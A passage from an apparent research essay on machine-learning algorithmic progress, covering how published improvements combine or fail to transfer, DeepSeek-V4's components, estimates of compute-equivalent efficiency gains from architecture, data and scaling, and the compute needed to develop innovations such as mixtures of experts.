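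*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a further round of merging, in which researchers added several newer parts to Rainbow. The most valuable was a larger image network from Impala, a 2018 system. On five Atari games, where a score of 1 is human level, Rainbow scored 6.3 with only this network added and 7.7 with all the new parts. The other parts therefore contributed too, though the Impala network accounted for most of the gain.

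### Transformer modifications that did not transfer

Rainbow's six extensions were chosen because they had worked. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) took a much broader sample in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single code base at Google and trained each version with the same settings. The baseline had 223 million weights. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

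Only 15 of the 51 variants in the results finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and two of those improved on it by less than 0.01, which is little more than the variation between identical runs. Most of the variants that clearly helped made small changes to the activation function or normalization, added weights or computation, or used methods that researchers had originally developed in the same code base.

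The last group is worrying because it suggests that some methods depend on details of the software their inventors tested them in. Mistakes in the rebuilt versions are a less likely explanation, since Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct.

Another possible explanation is that some methods needed different settings from the fixed ones. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. The test covered only one method, and tuning did help it.

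*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion weights. Only two changes clearly improved the average score on twelve language tests after a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those two failed to train stably at 3 billion weights. Combining changes did not help much either. Normalizing the queries and keys in attention added 0.5 percentage points, and a method for ignoring distracting words added 0.4, but the two together added only 0.2. Chance may explain these small differences.

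A count of published improvements therefore greatly overstates how many branches can be merged. Even successful improvements can be alternatives to each other. Five of the 15 that Narang and colleagues found successful were versions of the same gated activation function, and a layer needs only one of them. Counting those five as one branch leaves 11.

All 51 attempts count when estimating how much a larger field could speed up the search, because the failures took work too. The search produced 11 improvements by a generous count. More people would have found these sooner, but the other changes would still have failed.

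A failed retest also doesn't show that a method is useless. Some methods work only with suitable settings, or in combination with another method that nobody has invented yet. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a method called hyper-connections lowered the average score by two points, and training with it broke down at 3 billion weights. A repaired version is now part of a much larger model.

### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

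*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. The model is a Transformer with changes to almost every part, including its mixture of experts. A mixture of experts replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them.

The table gives the main methods and their dates. "Any" means that researchers could have found the method before or after any other in the table, once they had attention and shortcuts. These are judgements based on how the methods work, because nobody has tested the possible orders.

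| Part | Method | Date | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Rotary encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | 2021 | any |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, which is layer normalization without subtracting the mean | 2019 | any |
| Activation | SwiGLU, in which one set of values gates another | 2020 | any |
| Attention | Multi-query attention | 2019 | any |
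| Attention | DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects a few earlier tokens to attend to | 2025 | any |
| Attention | Compressed sparse attention, which merges neighbouring tokens before selecting | 2026 | after sparse and multi-query attention |
| Expert routing | Mixture of experts | 2017 | any |
| Expert routing | DeepSeekMoE, with smaller experts and some that every token uses | 2024 | after mixture of experts |
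| Expert routing | Balancing the experts' workloads with little or no extra loss term | 2024 | after mixture of experts |
| Shortcuts | Hyper-connections, with several parallel shortcuts | 2024 | any |
| Shortcuts | Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | 2026 | after hyper-connections |
| Optimizer | Muon, which adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole | 2024 | any |

Eight of the twelve methods could have come in any order. The other four built on earlier methods in the table, but none of those earlier methods depended on another in the table. If combining everything counts as one more result, there are thirteen results and the longest chain is three. If each result took equally long, working in parallel could have made the whole process at most 4.3 times faster. RMSNorm, gated activations and mixtures of experts were also among the methods that did well in Narang and colleagues' tests.

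Other models also suggest that these parts can work separately, because they leave out different ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, four of which use rotary encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU without experts. One model with experts nearly matches one without them that trained on the same data, while using a seventh as many weights per token. Experts therefore save computation, but the other parts work without them. Mixtures of experts don't need the Transformer either, since researchers first used the 2017 version with LSTMs.

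Some designs also work without rotary encoding. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot AI's newest large model has no position encoding. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model also uses attention residuals, which let a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues had found that a version of this method lowered the average score by six points under their fixed settings.

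Hyper-connections are the clearest case of one part needing another. An ordinary shortcut carries one vector past each layer. Hyper-connections carry several, stacked in a matrix X, and update them by

new X = B · X + C · F(A · X),

where F is the layer, A combines the vectors into its input, C distributes its output, and B mixes the vectors that bypass it. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many layers. If B enlarges the signal by 10% per layer, 60 layers enlarge it about 300-fold. The 2026 version makes every entry of B non-negative and every row and column sum to 1. B can then only average the vectors and cannot amplify them, however many layers there are. Nobody would have needed this repair without the original hyper-connections.

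*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot added QK-clip to Muon to stop unstable training. QK-clip shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon, but it applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, which prevents the same problem, so DeepSeek left QK-clip out. Normalizing queries and keys dates from 2020. Large models trained with Muon may need some control on attention scores, which either method can provide.

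### Combining as a serial step

A full combination can't be finished until all its branches exist. Six branches of twelve months each and three months of combining would take one team 75 months. Six teams working in parallel could finish in 15 months, only five times as fast. If one branch took 24 months, the six teams would need 27 months, even though the other five branches would be finished after twelve.

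Combining separately developed methods requires adapting them to each other. Hessel and colleagues had to rewrite multi-step learning to work with distributions instead of averages. They also changed the error measure in prioritized replay and gave the dueling network 51 outputs for each action. DeepSeek had a similar problem with rotary encoding because its compressed attention uses the same vectors as keys and values. The rotations meant for the keys also altered the output, so DeepSeek had to add an opposite rotation afterwards.

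The combined system also needs new settings. Hessel and colleagues could not search all the combinations, so they tuned the most sensitive settings by hand, one at a time. A full run took about ten days. Because each adjustment could depend on the result of the previous one, the tuning was serial, unlike the final evaluation.

Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 hours of processor time, based on 57 games, five runs per game, and five days per run. Testing all 64 combinations of the six extensions would take about 2.2 million hours, or 250 years on one processor. But the runs don't depend on one another, so with enough processors they could all finish in about five days.

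Researchers can start combining branches before all of them exist. Double Q-learning, prioritized replay and dueling networks had already been partly merged by 2016. Distributional learning and noisy networks appeared in the summer of 2017, and Rainbow followed in October. When earlier branches have already been merged, only the newest ones need to be added in the last step. Members of the Rainbow team had also worked on those newest branches, so they may have started combining them before they were published.

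Combining branches can also add links to the chain by exposing faults that nobody saw in the separate parts. QK-clip and the repaired hyper-connections both came from trying to use a promising method in a larger system. More teams could look for a repair at the same time, but only after someone had found the fault.

Training a single model can follow the same pattern. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five copies in parallel, each on a different kind of task, such as search or scientific reasoning. The slowest took 4.7 days. Averaging the copies' weights into one model took a few minutes and kept most of the gains, but the merged model had weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar software formats. Fine-tuning to correct them took another 8.6 days, almost twice as long as the parallel stage.

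## Dividing efficiency gains among separate innovations

The compute-equivalent gain expresses every improvement as a saving in training compute, which makes it easy to compare a small change to normalization with the move from LSTMs to the Transformer. This comparison is not as easy with game scores, which Hessel and colleagues used to measure Rainbow's extensions, or with loss, which Narang and colleagues mainly used to measure changes to the Transformer.

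Suppose method A needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 3, method B needs 2 × 10¹⁸, and method C needs 10¹⁸. B's efficiency gain over A is a factor of 4, C's gain over B is a factor of 2, and C's gain over A is a factor of 8. Because gains multiply, their logarithms add, so each step can have a share of the total logarithm. The step from A to B gets ln 4 / ln 8, or 67%, and the step from B to C gets the remaining 33%. These figures hold only at a loss of 3. At a loss of 2, B's gain over A might be a factor of 50, or infinite if A never reaches that loss.

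### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 by how much compute they needed to match AlexNet. In their version, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right category for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. The compute needed to reach that level fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. The table lists the networks that held the record and each one's share of the efficiency gain, calculated using logarithms and rounded.

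| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

Each row describes a whole network, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one method. Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalization, residual shortcuts and automated searches for good architectures, among other things, but they do not divide the 44-fold gain among them.

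The total gain also depends on the accuracy threshold. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed to classify 60% of pictures correctly on the first guess halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves every 0.7 months. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, explains that an old network can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes later methods look less valuable.

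For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to about 230 published systems from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law used in the Chinchilla work and let the effective size of a model and its dataset grow with time:

L = E + A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, t the time in years since a reference date and E the loss that no model can go below. The constants a and b are the yearly rates of progress. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if physical compute stays constant.

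Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Their central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Because the error compounds, the range of possible gains is very wide. Halving every 22 months would give only about 30-fold, while halving every 2 months would give an implausible gain of more than 10¹⁶-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and note that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

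They also estimated that the Transformer contributed a 9.6-fold gain, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### Compute and algorithms that rise together

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between laboratories and affect how much data and compute each one chooses to use. Companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets, in which case the fit would attribute some of the methods' gains to data and understate progress. But a company with better methods may stay ahead with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more, and the fit would then overstate progress.

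Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dates and dataset sizes but setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to guess.

He thinks the error in the real estimate may be larger still. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for data, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The yearly rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

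That correction applies to the rate, so if it held for all compute, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. The correction is probably too large, since later experiments found gains of more than 3-fold even in tiny models. Whitfill calls it a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the size of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Whitfill suggests that researchers run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or look for something that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

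### Testing the parts one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one part at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss is roughly equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU, an ungated activation | 1.17 |
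| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | RMSNorm after each sublayer | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | Layer normalization before each sublayer | 1.09 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | SGD | 1.67 |

The schedule for changing the step size during training made a difference of less than 5%.

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, reverting the activation, normalization, position encoding and step-size schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole move from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

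They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run much worse there than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is. But the size of the overlap is uncertain. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33 and 7.9, but the individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not very far below the predicted 3.55.

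At this scale, a decade of changes to the network itself therefore improved efficiency less than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues also included rough estimates from other papers of 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is only 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

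Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in larger models. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million weights and Transformers with up to 29 million, then fitted the best results at each level of compute, C, with

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can go below.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
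| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The larger α is, the faster the loss falls as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's gain therefore grows as C^0.39, so it increases 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels typical of 2017, the curves imply a gain of about 77-fold.

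The two Transformers have almost the same α, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made since 2017 as a constant gain. If the small difference in α is real, it would add about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute.

The other gain that grows with compute comes from correcting Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without an experiment. They assumed that the Chinchilla law was right, worked out the loss of a model that followed Kaplan's advice, and then calculated the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best division.

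By their formulas, Kaplan's advice for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP leads to a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, a 3.7-fold saving in compute. The saving is only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 18-fold at 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues had earlier calculated, in a similar way, a 2- to 4-fold saving for the largest models of the time. Both calculations assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

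Put together and extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the gains come to 3,360-fold.

| Step | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Mixtures of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| All steps | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

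The Transformer's share is

ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 = 72%.

Dividing 352 by 3,360 would give it a 10% share, but the same method would give the second step 0.1%, and the shares would add up to far less than 100%.

Ho and colleagues had put the Transformer's share at 23%. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups treat the growth of the Transformer's advantage with scale. In Ho and colleagues' model, its gain is almost the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵, so nearly all its added benefit from larger training runs appears as later algorithmic progress.

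### Exponential progress without new ideas

Suppose developers switched to a Transformer with a mixture of experts and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at historical rates of compute growth, the Transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. After six years, the gain would be almost 19 times as large. Compared with a dense Transformer (one without experts), the same models' gain would stay at 2.

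Both measurements are correct, but the first includes the growing disadvantage of a design that nobody uses any more. Someone who sees only that measurement might conclude that researchers are steadily finding improvements and expect this to continue with a fixed supply of chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this into a simple contrast. The usual model takes capability to be A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles capability. An extreme alternative is

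capability = min(A, T) · T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect until T also grows. The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the usual model, which seems too strong given how small the networks were.

The zero also depends on an assumption about mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grew with compute. If either is right, progress since the dense Transformer has not been flat. Replacing the 2-fold gain with the 7-fold one would raise the total to about 11,800-fold, and the move from LSTMs would account for a smaller share, 63%.

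### How far to trust the total

The LSTM experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger. With the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The share from the move to the Transformer varies less than the total, from about 63% at the low end to 78% at the high end if the other two steps stay the same.

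The statistical error on each α is tiny, but the LSTM may not have been well tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, removing the dropout recommended in 2017 lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers at larger sizes too. But all the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

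Observational data is not yet enough to tell whether the gains grow with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark scores to estimate the gains and found a range of 0.1 to 1.6 of its capability units per year. It had too few models at widely different levels of compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold. It leaves out datasets and tokenization, which Gundlach and colleagues considered too uncertain to include. Including their upper estimates for those two, 3-fold and 1.68-fold, would close most of the gap, although agreement with a figure as uncertain as 22,000 would be only weak evidence that the total is right.

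### Better data

Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large part of the gain. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, yet performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to a training set that is larger and much closer to the benchmark tasks. He says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the claim by training both a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of the two years, with compute held fixed.

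Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same experiment with model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and the newest design a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

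Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but the newest design and the newest data together gained 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the design to an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores across the combinations. That result concerns test scores and does not guarantee that savings in compute multiply. Patel and Han also trained each combination in that comparison only once.

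These results do not contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their work leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest step Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also measured test scores, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed kind of text and so could not have detected the benefit of better data.

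The effect of filtering on large models is less clear. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper reporting that, with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best.

Ho finds the case for data persuasive but incomplete. His Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate a larger model, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Gains like that could explain a lot of rapid progress, but some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than the growing advantage of an old architecture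 does.

### Five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts the advances into five categories, only some of which produce a compute-equivalent gain.

| Category | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer | The Transformer, then under 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer texts | Attention that uses less memory | Important, size unknown |
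| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, imitation of larger models | Important, size uncertain |
| New abilities | Human feedback, reasoning, images | Not a matter of efficiency |

He got his figure of under tenfold by multiplying rough estimates of perhaps 3-fold for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues covered, and 2-fold for whatever they missed. It amounts to about 30% a year.

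Byrnes thinks some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Amodei has guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then raise the share back to 60%, they could report a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but anyone who had counted the new chips at 60% use would already have included that gain.

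Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the core algorithm, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Many other combinations would fit equally well.

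### What the shares leave open about order

An innovation's share of the total efficiency gain measures the size of the step, not whether it needed an earlier one. Suppose three innovations improve efficiency by factors of 100, 3 and 3. On a log scale, the first accounts for 68% of the total gain whether the three form a chain or are independent. If each takes a year to develop, three teams would need three years to complete a chain but only one year if the innovations are independent.

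Gains concentrated in a few large steps are therefore not evidence of a long dependency chain. Two steps account for 88% of Gundlach and colleagues' total, and by themselves they could form a chain of at most two. The evidence that the Chinchilla correction had to come after the Transformer is that it corrected advice about scaling Transformers, not that it accounts for 16% of the total.

The accounting can also hide links between advances by combining them in a single row. The row for the move from an LSTM to an early Transformer, a 352-fold gain, covers sequence-to-sequence learning, attention, self-attention and the Transformer itself, along with layer normalization and the shortcut connections that came from image recognition. Nobody has divided the gain among these advances. That would require training the intermediate designs, such as an LSTM with attention, at several scales.

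A step that accounts for a small share of the efficiency gains can still be necessary. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm saves little compute but makes training more reliable. Patel and Han think that work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by removing faults that appear only in big models or long runs. Such a method can have an efficiency gain close to 1x in a small model and still be needed to train a large one.

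The shares are more useful for judging the effect of a delay. A five-year delay to SwiGLU would have made training slightly more expensive, while the same delay to the Transformer would have made it much more expensive by 2023, though the increase would have been far smaller at 2012 compute levels. The shares don't measure how many people it would have taken to find either one sooner.

Overlap between gains is a little more informative. When two methods together yield less than the product of their separate gains, each provides part of what the other does, so the field could more easily have managed with only one of them. Patel and Han report that gains from designs and data are nearly independent, which suggests that people could have worked on both at once. But even when two methods' gains are independent, one method may have been needed to develop the other. Some of the newest text collections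 use a trained model to pick out useful pages, and DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT.

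## Advances that had to wait for more compute

Researchers cite the methods they build on but seldom the computers they use, so a graph based on citations leaves compute out. Yet more compute can be the last thing a method needs. Some methods help only in large models. Others also help in small models, but too little for a small experiment to detect.

Suppose a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.9 in a run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the gain grows by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. The method makes models slightly worse at 10¹⁷ FLOP and breaks even at about 2 × 10¹⁷. At 10²² FLOP, matching its results without it would take nearly seven times as much compute. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁷ FLOP per run would have good reason to reject the method.

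A small gain is hard to detect even when it is real. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern Transformer, a 5% saving in compute lowers a loss of 5.3 by about 0.015, which is not much more than the variation between identical runs. A tenfold saving would lower the same loss by 0.66, which would be easy to detect.

Small runs can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If only a large run can show whether a method works, any advance that depends on the method has to wait for that run.

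### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their direct predecessors. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

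| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not given |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not given |
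| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not given |

Nine of the 36 advances used very few FLOP. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results were as good. Most of them still needed a lot of hardware, because a method for coordinating hundreds of chips can't be tested on just a few.

Among the other innovations, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Only one of the 15 innovations on the list from before 2022 used more than 10²² FLOP, compared with 11 of the 21 since then. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year, but the speed a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold, so much of the growth came from spending more. A wait that more money can shorten is easier to reduce than a wait for better chips.

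Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. If the trend continued at the same rate, the median innovation, excluding those that use hardly any compute, would use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be more or less than they needed. The totals leave out failed runs, the earlier research behind each paper and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use less, and Barnett expects that a shortage would push them towards smaller experiments and less compute-intensive methods.

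The Chinchilla work used about 10²³ FLOP to correct Kaplan's advice on model size and data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes: the models were small, the parameter count left out some weights, and the learning-rate warmup had a fixed length. A careful group could have avoided the last two without a large computer, so the big runs may not have been the only way to find the mistake.

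### Small tests of compute-dependent methods

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues distinguished compute-independent innovations, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which give little or no benefit at low compute but a large one at high compute. They classed the Transformer and mixtures of experts as compute-dependent, and estimated their gains from published results at 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold, respectively. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

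They tested some of the classifications on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each version trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Modification | Expected type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
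| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier tokens | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two with FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, as the classification predicts. But neither became useful by this measure, so the experiment shows a trend but no actual benefit. The supposedly independent gains together fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show where that decline would stop.

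The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42 and multi-query attention with 3.535, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. Both should therefore have scored at least 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition of gain. If the losses are right, the evidence for compute-dependence is stronger than the gains suggest.

The main benefit of multi-query attention is that a trained model generates text faster, which a comparison of training loss doesn't measure. In the original 2019 experiments, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. This speedup mattered much less before people ran large models for millions of users.

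### Mixtures of experts

Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts, but other groups have measured how their gain changes with compute. In each layer, a small network called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The program runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = g₁ · E₁(x) + g₂ · E₂(x) + …,

where x is the token's vector, E₁ and E₂ are chosen experts and each weight g comes from an expert's score.

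Each expert learns from only a fraction of the text. If the router picks 12 of 384 experts, the average expert sees one token in 32. A model with experts therefore tends to need more text to benefit from its extra weights. This seems to explain an early disagreement about whether the gain from routing grows or shrinks as models get larger. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reports that it shrinks, but all its models trained on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones were short of data.

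In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training text, tried smaller experts, and found the opposite trend: the advantage of using experts grows with compute. By their formula, a model with experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 20 times as much, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the ordinary model needs more than 40 times as much. In their fits, doubling the text reduces the part of the loss due to limited text by 9.7% with experts and 8.4% without. Doubling the model's size helps slightly less with experts than without, so the advantage grows because models with experts gain more from additional text.

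Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and predicted a much smaller gain, just over 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. To test this prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion weights. The two finished with nearly the same loss. The mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a range of tests, compared with 44.0 for the ordinary model, but did much worse on one set of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 against 48.0.

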